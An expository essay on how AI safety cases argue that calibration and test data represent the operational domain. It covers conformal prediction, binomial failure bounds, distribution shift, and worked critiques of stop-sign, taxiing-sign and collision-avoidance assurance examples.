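# Exchangeability and representativeness of the operational domain as claims in AI safety cases

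## The coverage guarantee and the assumption it rests on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for regulators for decades, and AI developers have started to write them too. The argument supports a main claim, for instance that a delivery robot can drive on the pavements of a given town without hurting people more often than an agreed rate. Few main claims can be proved directly, so the argument breaks the main claim into sub-claims, such as that the robot notices pedestrians, that it judges their distance well enough, and that its brakes work. Each sub-claim needs its own evidence, such as test reports, logs or a mathematical derivation.

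Some sub-claims are quantitative, such as that a robot's error in judging distance stays under 40 centimetres at least 95% of the time, or that fewer than one trip in a thousand ends in a collision. Engineers can support such claims statistically even when the system contains a neural network that nobody can inspect in detail. They usually set a threshold or estimate a failure rate from calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The resulting number holds for conditions that resemble the calibration data. A safety case must therefore also state and support the claim that the conditions of use resemble those data, which is called the representativeness claim.

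Two descriptions of the conditions of use matter here. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work; some authors call it the target application scope. For the robot it might read "paved footways in three named towns, daylight, dry or rain, up to 6 km/h". The operational profile adds how often each of those conditions occurs in real use, for example rain on a quarter of trips. Two robots can share an ODD and have quite different profiles. (The robot is a made-up example, and so are all its figures.)

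### Split conformal prediction and the rank argument

Conformal prediction is a method for putting an error margin around the output of any predictive model. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. The version that practitioners use most, split conformal prediction, takes four steps, given here as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set them out:

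1. Train the model on one data set and freeze it. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly an output fits the true answer, with larger meaning worse. For the robot, the score is the absolute error in distance.
2. Compute the score on each of n calibration examples.
3. Pick a tolerated error rate α, sort the scores, and take as threshold the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
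4. For each new input, output the set of all answers whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 1000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 40 centimetres, the robot assumes each obstacle could be anywhere within 40 centimetres of its estimated position.

The method guarantees that the prediction set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This coverage guarantee makes only one assumption about the data, which is exchangeability. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) defines variables as exchangeable if reordering them in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are some dependent draws, such as cards dealt from a shuffled pack, where each card affects the next but every order is equally likely.

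The proof uses the rank of the new case's score when it is pooled with the 999 calibration scores. Suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1000. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is at most the 950th smallest calibration score, that is, when its rank among all 1000 is 950 or lower. This has probability 950/1000. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), and step 3 chooses the smallest k for which this is at least 1 − α. The denominator is n + 1 because the new score is ranked too. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the guarantee is close to exact.

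This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor distance estimator also has 95% coverage, but its threshold is larger, perhaps four metres, so the robot can hardly move. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) also note, in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, that such a threshold exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1. This requires at least 19 examples for 95% coverage, 999 for 99.9% and 999,999 for a tolerated error of one in a million.

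A team can easily break the guarantee by mistake, even when the data are exchangeable. Suppose it scores two trained models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lower error. The chosen model is no longer guaranteed 1 − α coverage, a result Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise. The team picked the model because it did well on these 999 examples, and the new case had no part in that choice, so it is no longer interchangeable with them.

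### What one calibration set delivers

The 95% is marginal coverage, an average over which 999 examples the team happened to collect and which case the robot meets next. A team that deploys a robot calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of trips, so it has more use for calibration-conditional coverage, which is the coverage of that particular threshold over future cases.

If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and F(t) is the probability that a score is at most t, then the values F(score) are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the model. The coverage of the threshold is the 950th smallest of 999 such values, so it follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution. Its mean is 0.95 and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.0475/1001, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in twenty therefore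 yields a threshold whose true coverage is below 93.8%, and about 48% yield one whose coverage is below 95%.

A safety case that requires 95% coverage with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data can use a slightly higher threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues set it by running the same procedure at a stricter nominal level, which they calculate from the Beta distribution of coverage. For n = 999, the threshold is the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th.

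This refinement requires an extra assumption as well as some extra width. Exchangeability alone suffices for the marginal guarantee but not for the Beta law, which Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for independent draws from one distribution. Suppose only 1000 cases exist, all with different scores, and the team draws 999 of them at random for calibration. The case left over is exchangeable with the rest, and the threshold covers it in 95% of such draws. But each calibration set determines which case is left over, so the coverage of its threshold is either 100% or zero. This would also be true of a larger pool with one case left out. Shafer and Vovk make the related point that confidence in general applies to the procedure before anyone has seen the data, and that someone who has seen the data may want to withdraw a bet at 95% odds.

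### Counting failures

A safety team often needs only the system's failure rate rather than a prediction set. The standard tool is a binomial bound. The team runs n independent trials, counts x failures, and works out which failure rates p are compatible with so few. The exact one-sided version of Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method sets the upper limit at the p for which x or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%. At any higher rate, x or fewer failures would be less likely than that.

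If the failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. By this rule of three, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence after n trials without a failure. Three hundred trips without a failure support a rate under 1%, and three thousand support a rate under 0.1%. A single failure in the three thousand raises the limit to about 0.16%.

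Conformal thresholds and failure counts share this arithmetic. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) derives the binomial formula for a threshold that leaves r of the calibration scores above it. When r = 0, the threshold is the largest score, and the formula reduces to the one behind the rule of three.

The resemblance has misled people, though. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) criticises several control engineering papers that scored each run 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, applied the calibration-conditional theorem, and took the result as a bound on the probability of an unsafe run. Its counterexample uses two calibration runs. At suitable settings, the procedure outputs "safe or unsafe" if both runs fail and "safe" otherwise. The theorem guarantees that, with probability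 at least E², the output covers at least 1 − E of future runs. Suppose the true failure rate is 30% and E is 20%, so that the guaranteed probability is 4%. Both runs fail 9% of the time, and the output "safe or unsafe" then covers every future run. The theorem therefore holds, since 9% exceeds 4%. In the other 91% of cases the output is "safe", and it would be wrong to conclude that the failure rate is at most 20%. The paper recommends the ordinary binomial interval for bounding the probability of an unsafe run, and its argument looks correct.

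### When deployment differs from calibration

So far the new case has come from the same source as the calibration data. Drop that now. Keep F(t) for the probability that a calibration case scores at most t, and let G(t) be the same probability in deployment. Let D be the largest gap between the two curves, taken over all values of t; statisticians know it as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Write q for the threshold, which depends on the calibration data alone, and assume that the deployment case is independent of those data. Then:

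Coverage in deployment, for a given threshold, is G(q) ≥ F(q) − D.

Averaged over calibration sets, F(q) is at least 1 − α, so deployment coverage is at least 1 − α − D.

D is at most the total variation distance between the two score distributions, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Paul and Kuchibhotla define both distances, and the inequality follows because D covers only events of the form "the score is at most t", while total variation covers all events. The total variation distance between the distributions of the full data (images, weather, true distances) is at least as large, since computing a score from the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) contains the same derivation with total variation in place of D, for a setting where the distribution of the data depends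 on which model is in use. That is a realistic complication, because pedestrians may well behave differently around a robot once there are fifty robots in town.

These quantities can differ widely. Suppose rain made up 5% of the calibration examples but makes up 25% of real trips, and nothing else differs. The 40-centimetre margin holds 70% of the time in rain and 96.3% of the time in dry weather, which averages to 95% on the calibration data. In deployment the average is 0.75 × 96.3% + 0.25 × 70%, or 89.7%, so the error rate roughly doubles. The total variation distance between the two weather mixes is 0.20, so a safety case based only on this distance could claim at most 75% coverage. The gap between the score curves at the threshold is only 0.053, but measuring it requires scores from rainy trips.

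The same inequality has a much larger relative effect when failure rates are small. Because failure is an event, its rate in deployment is at most the calibration failure rate plus the total variation distance. The three thousand failure-free trips support a rate under 0.1%, but if they differ from real use by a total variation distance of one percentage point, the supportable figure rises to 1.1%, eleven times worse. This is the worst case, in which the whole mismatch consists of failures. To rule it out using this inequality, however, a team has to show that the two distributions agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and hardly any evidence about operating conditions is that precise.

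*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known general result of this kind. It requires no assumption about the joint distribution of the n + 1 cases. For each calibration example, take the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after that example and the new case swap places. The loss of coverage is at most the sum of these n distances divided by n + 1. If the data are exchangeable, swaps leave the distribution unchanged and the loss is zero. If the cases are independent but come from different distributions, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the calibration example and the new case, so for a plain shift the two-line argument above gives a tighter bound. The result is most useful for dependent data, which the two-line argument does not cover.

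Barber and colleagues also let the user give less weight to examples that probably resemble the new case less, such as old ones. On Australian electricity usage data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near it. But the user must fix the weights without looking at the data, and Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who applies the method implicitly assumes the weighted sum of distances is small. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical utility of such corrections "debatable" in conformal prediction, because the correction helps only when the two distributions are close, and more calibration data do not bring them closer.

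### Four parts of the representativeness claim

The claim that "the calibration data represent the conditions of use" combines several assertions, and different evidence bears on each. Four of them are useful to consider separately.

The calibration data and deployment must have the same support, meaning that every condition that occurs in use also occurs in the data. If the robot encounters snow and no calibration example contains snow, the calibration scores carry no information about its errors there. In the variant of the method that sets a separate threshold for each condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues define the threshold as infinite for a condition without examples, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. An ODD can exclude snow, but the safety case then needs some estimate of how often the robot will end up in snow anyway, which the stop-sign case treats as a separate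 probability.

Conditions must also occur with the same frequencies, which the operational profile describes. The rain example showed the damage a wrong mix can do. How much it matters depends on how much the scores vary between conditions. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) bounds the coverage error within one condition by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between that condition's scores and the pooled scores. If errors had the same distribution in rain and dry weather, the mix would not matter.

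Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a weighted version of the method that corrects for wrong frequencies. It weights each calibration score by its condition's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the data. Each rainy example would count 25/5 = 5 times and each dry one 75/95, or about 0.8 times, which restores the 95% guarantee. This works only if the team knows the deployment frequencies and the ratio is finite, and a finite ratio again requires shared support. Although equal frequencies imply equal support, it is useful to keep the two separate because reweighting can correct wrong frequencies but not missing support.

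The relation between inputs and correct answers must also stay the same. Suppose a technician remounts the robot's camera ten centimetres lower. The images may look much as before, but an image that used to correspond to a distance of two metres now corresponds to a different one. The weighting by conditions just described assumes that this relation is fixed, so it doesn't help here. Comparing calibration images with new images doesn't help either, because the change is in the answers. A subtler version occurs in medicine when a disease becomes more common but its appearance on a scan does not change, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call label shift. The same ambiguous scan is then more likely to come from a sick patient than before. Label shift has its own reweighting scheme, which needs the new frequency of the disease.

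Finally, the n in every formula above must count observations that are exchangeable with the next one. If the 999 examples are video frames from nine trips of 111 frames each, neighbouring frames show the same street in the same light. Swapping one of them with a frame from a future trip would change the joint distribution, even if each frame on its own followed the right distribution. The unit of exchangeability is then the trip, and nine trips are fewer than the 19 that a 95% threshold requires. Counting frames and discounting for their correlation also falls short. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames of one trip, the usual formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample size of 999/(1 + 110 × 0.5), or about 18 independent frames.

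If all four parts hold exactly, the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and the guarantee applies in full. The four parts are sufficient but not strictly necessary, because only the scores have to match. Barber and colleagues point out that drift in features the model ignores may leave the errors unchanged. For example, a new colour of paving stone need not matter if the distance estimates do not depend on it. But the claim that the model ignores a feature is empirical and also needs evidence.

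### Why the bound is no evidence for its own assumption

If a team uses one calibration set for two towns, one where conditions match the calibration data perfectly and one where it snows every day, it computes the same threshold and obtains the same certificate of 95% coverage for both. The calculation doesn't take the conditions of use into account. The rank argument assumes exchangeability, so the certificate is not evidence that exchangeability holds in either town.

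More calibration data do not change the gap D between the calibration distribution and real use. Increasing the calibration set from 999 to 99,999 examples shrinks the standard deviation of the coverage from 0.7 to 0.07 percentage points, so the team knows much more precisely what happens under the calibration distribution, but only there. Checking coverage on another held-out part of the same data set does not help either, because that part shares any defects of the whole. A large n can even do some harm in a safety case if a reviewer mistakes a narrow interval for evidence that the data represent real use.

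The direct way to measure D would be to collect labelled cases from deployment and compare the two score curves, but a team with enough of these cases would simply calibrate on them. In practice, teams instead use lists of conditions that the data should contain, audits of how the data was produced, two-sample tests on unlabelled inputs, simulation, or recorded traffic from an earlier version of the system. Each of these covers some of the four parts and misses others. Unlabelled inputs, for example, can reveal missing conditions and wrong frequencies but not a change in the correct answers. These methods also don't usually produce a number that could replace D in the inequality, so a safety case can contain a proven bound that depends on an assumption resting on judgement.

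## Stop-sign recognition and the chance of use outside the intended scope

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues tried to replace part of that judgement with numbers. Their example is a car that must stop at every stop sign, using a trained model that reports whether a camera image shows one. The dangerous error is a silent miss, where the model fails to report a sign that is there and nothing warns the rest of the car that the report may be wrong. The safety case allows a silent miss with probability at most 0.002 and requires 0.9999 confidence in that limit. The intended scope, their term for the ODD, is "public streets in Germany". All the figures are illustrations, not measurements.

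### Building up the bound

The simplest version assumes that the car never leaves the scope. The team collects 100,000 images of stop signs from German streets, counts the misses, and applies the one-sided binomial bound from the previous section. Fewer than 149 misses are enough to support the claim that the model misses less than one sign in 500. A model that missed one sign in 500 would miss 200 of the 100,000 on average, and would miss fewer than 149 in less than one in 10,000 such tests.

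Cars do leave the scope, however. A driver crosses into France, or the authorities redesign the sign. Write m for the miss rate inside the scope and s for the probability that the car is outside it. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the model always fails there:

P(silent miss) ≤ m(1 − s) + s

With s = 0.0005, m can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The chance of use outside the intended scope, which the test does not measure, accounts for a quarter of the tolerated risk.

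The next two steps recover some of the permitted miss rate. Many systems estimate their own uncertainty while running and can warn the car when an output seems doubtful, so that it slows down or hands over to the driver. Suppose such a monitor catches 85 of 200 known misses. At a confidence level of 0.9999, the lower limit on its success rate is about 0.30, which raises the permitted miss rate to about 0.0021. The car can also check its GPS position. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and GPS catches 99% of that, the check removes 49.5% of the out-of-scope risk and raises the permitted miss rate to 0.0025.

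Finally, Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of the test images are mislabelled and that each wrong label hides a real miss. This lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.001 in every version.

| Version (each adds to the one above) | Permitted miss rate | Misses allowed | Permitted rate with label faults | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car never leaves the scope | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
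| Outside the scope with probability 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Monitor catches 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 161 | 0.0011 | 76 |
| GPS catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 192 | 0.0015 | 106 |

Kläs and colleagues give the counts 149 and 64. The others follow from the same binomial formula and may be off by one.

### Checking the algebra

The formula for the monitor contains a small slip. A monitor that catches a share c of in-scope misses leaves m(1 − s)(1 − c) of them, so the exact bound is

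P(silent miss) ≤ m(1 − s)(1 − c) + s

The paper uses m(1 − s − c) + s, which is smaller than the exact expression by m × s × c because it subtracts the monitor's credit for all use of the car, when the credit applies only inside the scope. Here the difference is about 0.0000003 and does not matter, but it would matter for a system that often leaves its scope. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the paper's expression drops m, so any miss rate would pass, while the exact expression keeps 9% of m. The paper's condition that c is no larger than 1 − s does not prevent this.

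The confidence level needs a correction too. The binomial limit on misses and the limit on the monitor's success rate can each fail to hold with probability up to 0.0001. The combined claim relies on both, so its guaranteed confidence is only 0.9998. If the team also states the scope probability, the GPS figure and the label-fault rate at 0.9999 each, the guarantee for all five together is 0.9995. Stating each at 0.99998 restores 0.9999 overall, and would lower the 149 misses in the simplest case only to 144. The harder problem is that the confidence in a test result describes how often the procedure errs over repeated samples, while the confidence in an expert's estimate describes how strongly the expert believes it, so multiplying or adding them gives a number with no clear meaning.

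The illustrative figures are also somewhat inconsistent. A model that missed 200 of 100,000 signs would have an upper limit of about 0.0026 on its miss rate, which is too high even for the most lenient row of the table. The 200 misses used to evaluate the monitor would therefore have to come from other data, or the credit given to the monitor would have to be based on fewer misses.

Label faults also make the monitor's success rate less certain. The team measures that rate on misses that the labels reveal, then credits the monitor with catching 30% of all misses, including those hidden by wrong labels. Kläs and colleagues themselves note that images that are hard to label are often hard for the model. If the monitor caught none of the hidden misses, the permitted rate in the third row would be about 0.0007 instead of 0.0011. The 0.1% must also be the fault rate among images that actually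 show a stop sign. If stop signs appear in 1% of a large mixed collection, an overall fault rate of 0.1% could mean that one stop sign in ten is mislabelled.

### How well anyone can know the out-of-scope probability

The bound rises almost one for one with the out-of-scope probability s. If the experts settle on 0.0005 but the true value is 0.002, out-of-scope use takes up the whole allowance, so even a model that never missed a German stop sign would not pass. An error by a factor of four is not unusual when people estimate rare events.

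Kläs and colleagues would derive s from records of where the fleet has driven, recorded images and how often signs have changed in the past. They acknowledge that s usually can't be derived from statistics alone, and they want the expert estimates to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9999, an expert's pessimistic values should turn out too low only once in 10,000 times. Showing this would take a record of many thousands of checked estimates, and nobody has such a record for sign redesigns.

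They make s a function of time that can only increase, because buildings, vehicles and signs drift away from what they were when the team took the pictures. This is one of the better ideas in the paper, and it gives the safety case an expiry date. Once s(t) passes roughly 0.0019, no result on 100,000 images can support the target, since even a test without a single miss leaves an upper limit of 0.00009 on the miss rate. (GPS pushes the date back, but only for the part of s that consists of driving abroad.)

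The assumption that the model always fails outside the scope overestimates its failure rate there. French stop signs also have the word STOP on them, and a model trained in Germany would probably recognize most of them. A team could collect French images and measure the failure rate, but then France would be inside the scope. The assumption is meant for changes that nobody has pictures of.

Kläs and colleagues are more sceptical about software that learns to recognise unfamiliar input. Measuring how often such a detector catches out-of-scope images would require a representative sample of them, and a team can only get a representative sample from inside the scope. It can measure false alarms and rank detectors on benchmark data, but it can't obtain an absolute detection rate. Kläs and colleagues recommend the detectors as a last line of defence and call it "questionable" to use them in a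 quantitative argument. This objection doesn't apply to GPS, because a national border is a line on a map. But GPS can't detect a new sign design or an altered streetscape, which make up the other half of the out-of-scope cases.

### The claim without a number

The test result depends on three claims about the data, which are part of the structure of the argument: the developers did not use the test images to build the model, the inputs follow the distribution of inputs in the scope, and the labels relate to the images as they do in the scope. Kläs and colleagues quantify only label correctness.

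This is odd given the paper's objection to the usual alternative, which is to argue, without quantifying the remaining risk, that the team reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Kläs and colleagues reject that argument for data quality because practitioners told them that making the remaining defects negligible would cost far more than anyone could reasonably spend. They conclude that the limitations need to be quantified, do so for wrong labels, and leave biased and incomplete data sets to future work. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, by Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), turns the three claims into a software tool that data scientists can use from their programming notebooks. Its worked example is again wrong labels, this time on traffic signs.

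The inequality from the previous section shows how much the missing number could matter. If the total variation distance between the test images and real encounters inside the scope is 0.01, a bound of 0.002 on the miss rate becomes 0.012. The actual miss rate can come close to that bound. Suppose that snow half covers 1% of the stop signs that cars meet, that the test set contains no such signs, and that the model misses all of them. The miss rate in use is then 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.01198. Even with no misses in 100,000 images and s = 0.0005, meeting the target of 0.002 requires a distance of at most 0.0014, or 0.0004 after allowing for wrong labels.

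The result also depends on where the scope ends. If the written scope excludes snow-covered signs, those 1% of encounters enter the calculation as s = 0.01 and the target is out of reach. If the scope is "public streets in Germany", it includes the same signs, the worst-case term does not apply to them, and the calculation meets the target. A team that describes its scope loosely therefore gets a better result than one that describes it carefully. This seems to me the main weakness of the argument, and better estimates of s would not fix it.

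The scope "public streets in Germany" does not specify a distribution. A sample that picks each German stop sign equally often gives a farm track the same weight as a busy junction, whereas a sample from car journeys gives the junction more weight. Each sample is representative of a different distribution. To make the claim precise, the team would have to name the operational profile, for example all approaches to stop signs by this car model in a given year, and draw the images from that.

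For rare failures, a bound on the ratio between how common each kind of scene is in use and in the test set is often more useful than a bound on the total variation distance. If no kind of scene is more than 1.3 times as common in use as in the test set, the miss rate in use is at most 1.3 times the tested one, so a tested rate of 0.0015 still meets the target of 0.002. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every kind of scene, including ones nobody thought to list, and any kind that occurs in use must also appear in the test set. But a team has a better chance of meeting it than of showing that the total variation distance is small enough.

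The definition of an observation matters just as much here. A car films a sign many times while approaching it. If the 100,000 images were 20 frames each of 5,000 signs, and the model either saw a sign in all its frames or in none, the test would contain 5,000 observations. At 0.9999 confidence, 5,000 successes support an upper bound of about 0.0018 on the miss rate, and the test would no longer support the claim if the model missed a single sign. Kläs and colleagues list autocorrelation among the threats to their data claims but do not include it in their equations.

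*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses the same difficulty in an aircraft system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs while taxiing. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from a system-level limit and derives what the image model must achieve. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It looks at 12 images and confirms the sign if at least 6 of them show it, so a per-image miss rate of 0.1 is low enough if the images are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, but says the assumption serves only to set the requirement, and that whoever verifies the system must use realistic, correlated data. This does not fully resolve the problem, because if all 12 images succeed or fail together, a model that exactly meets the per-image requirement misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. The per-image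 requirement would then be wrong, and only a test on whole approaches to a sign would reveal it.

### Other ways of stating the claim

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely cited method from the University of York, requires developers to specify the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. They must also state their assumptions about the operating environment. For example, a relevance requirement for a vehicle is that every image should come from a camera position like the one on the real car, which rules out aerial views. This is more concrete than requiring "representative" data, and a reviewer can check it by looking at the images.

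However, the headings together do not cover the claim that the binomial bound needs. Completeness roughly corresponds to shared support and accuracy to correct labels, but balance does not ensure the right frequencies. A data set with as many foggy images as clear ones is balanced, yet it badly misrepresents a country where fog is rare. Such a data set may be good for training a model, but it is bad for estimating the model's failure rate. As Kläs and colleagues observe, AMLAS has developers justify and document any gap between the data and the requirements, but provides no way to estimate how the gap affects the failure rate.

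*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) translates a safety argument into formal logic. In its example, a network draws boxes around pedestrians, and some boxes are too small. The engineers find the largest correction that any training image needs, 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height, and enlarge every box by those factors. The argument that this is safe has two premises, that the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes in the training data and that the training data are a faithful approximation of the operational design domain (ODD). The paper formally defines "faithful" to mean that any property the network's outputs have on every training image also holds on every image in the ODD.

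A theorem prover then failed to derive the conclusion because the argument had left out the premise that the labelled boxes contain the actual pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues sensibly conclude that someone who was 100% sure of both original premises, and combined these confidences by formula, would have been 100% sure of a conclusion that didn't follow. Kläs and colleagues use their 0.1% to fill the same gap between premises and conclusion.

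Cheng and colleagues call their version of faithfulness "extremely strong", and it is too strong to hold for any real data set. The formula covers every property, including that of being in the training set. All training images have this property, so by the formula all images in the ODD have it too, which means the training set must already contain every image the car will encounter there. A usable version has to restrict the properties or allow some probability of error, and allowing for error requires the distributions that Kläs and colleagues leave unquantified.

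Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that a written domain is the right thing to approximate. People describe a domain by weather, road layout and signage, but the network works on arrays of numbers, and what counts as familiar input may have little to do with those categories. Their example is a piece of street art that an object detector classified as a bus. They propose that engineers probe the model to find out where it works, then add monitors and other protection to cover the gaps, though they say they don't know how feasible this is.

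How serious this objection is for the stop-sign argument depends on how the team collected its images. If the 100,000 images are a true random sample of future encounters, the network's peculiarities don't weaken the argument, because scenes that confuse it appear in the sample about as often as on the road, even if nobody has identified them. If the team instead filled quotas from a list of conditions, such as rain and night, the objection is serious, because the list contains only the distinctions people thought of. Most teams work from lists, at least in part, because random driving yields too few rare cases.

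### Linking the domain to the running system

Since 2025 several groups have tried to tie the written domain to what the system observes in use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. It traces hazards to measurable conditions with numerical limits, such as 0.77 centimetres of rain per hour for heavy rain. A network of conditional probabilities then connects these conditions with the model's uncertainty and the scenario coverage of the data. While the car drives, the network turns current weather, road type and speed into a confidence score. Experts set most of the initial probabilities, although simulation or operating data can refine them later. The paper demonstrates the score in a driving simulator but reports no comparison with how often the detector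 failed, so a score of 0.9 does not yet mean that nine outputs in ten are right.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, raise confidence in a safety claim while monitors report no violations and lower it as soon as they report one. Their example is a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing. Because the quality of the data is uncertain, they manually add uncertainty to this result before using it. They also list the representativeness of the data among the things that a team reassesses only infrequently. A monitor that compares detections with ground truth in simulation can update the claim about recall, but nobody has an equivalent stream of evidence for representativeness.

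Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as clear weather by day or fog at dawn or dusk, and estimate a detector's performance in each. On a large public set of driving images, the detector found 65.3% of 24,650 pedestrians. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, and they estimate its detection rate there at 25%, starting from a uniform prior. These scenes contributed only 0.09% of the pedestrians, so they barely affect the pooled figure.

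Weighting the situations by how often they occur should then give the overall rate for real use. The weighted estimate was again 65.3%, with a stated uncertainty about 21 times larger. This agreement is to be expected if the weights come from the same images as the detections, because the calculation then just recombines the pooled data. The estimate would be evidence about deployment only if the weights came from the roads where the car will drive, and somebody still has to measure that operational profile. The car must also recognise its situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day detections as foggy dawn, the estimate for fog rose visibly even at small error rates, because there were only 22 genuine observations.

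## Airborne collision avoidance data that cover the domain in the wrong proportions

Kläs and colleagues had to assume that their stop-sign images followed the conditions on German roads. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the evidence it expects for such an assumption in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from 2024. Objective DM-07 requires applicants to verify, among other things, that their data are complete and representative. For completeness, applicants review the data against the ODD, for instance by dividing the domain into small boxes and counting the data points in each. For representativeness, they verify that the data were "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". Objective DM-08 adds a final check that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness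 and representativeness. Objective LM-16 also requires applicants to evaluate the trained model on "all pairs of ODD parameters".

Completeness corresponds to shared support, and representativeness corresponds to the right frequencies and the right unit of exchangeability. EASA suggests ordinary goodness-of-fit tests for simple parameters such as altitude, but warns that they may be too shallow for images. It gives no figure for how close the match must be.

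None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), the comment period closed in March 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

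### Simulated encounters and assumed targets

A collision avoidance system warns pilots when another aircraft may come too close and recommends a manoeuvre. Researchers have built two neural-network prototypes that imitate ACAS X, the next generation of these systems. The vertical one recommends climbing or descending, and the horizontal one recommends turns. Their inputs are a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft, and the time left until the two aircraft are closest. With so few inputs, judging whether the data represent the operational domain is about as easy as it ever gets.

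Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried to answer this question with data that the German Aerospace Center already had. For each prototype, they used 1.97 million rows of simulated flight states from runs that were not designed to show coverage. Each run starts about 55 seconds before closest approach, and the pilot's own aircraft starts to follow the system's advice about 30 seconds before closest approach.

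Judging whether data have the right distribution requires a target distribution to compare them with. Stefani and colleagues propose basing the target, in order of preference, on real operating data, reference simulations, a physical assumption, or expert knowledge or existing standards. For their demonstration, they used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions to set normal distributions for altitude difference and vertical speed and uniform distributions for the other parameters. They divided each parameter's range into 100 bins (20 for the intruder's speed) and compared the data with the target.

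| System and parameter | Range used | Bins filled | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382, Fail | 0.1682, Good |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507, Fail | 0.2357, Moderate |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002, Excellent | 0.0013, Excellent |
| Horizontal: distance to intruder | 173.95% | 100% | 0.0236, Excellent | 0.0212, Excellent |
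| Horizontal: bearing | 100% | 99.41% | 1.1164, Fail | 0.2782, Moderate |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 100% | 95.29% | 1.1599, Fail | 0.5563, Fail |
| Horizontal: intruder speed | 469.36% | 100% | 0.0444, Excellent | 0.0202, Excellent |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 272.62% | 100% | 0.0019, Excellent | 0.0060, Excellent |

The mismatch is clearest for relative altitude, where most rows lie within 500 feet of zero while the target spreads out to 2,800 feet on either side. The data would still nearly pass a check of support alone, because they reach across 93% of the permitted range and fill nearly 90% of the bins. A range use above 100% means that the simulations went outside the ODD. For intruder speed, the data span nearly five times the permitted interval. The comparison ignores rows outside the ODD.

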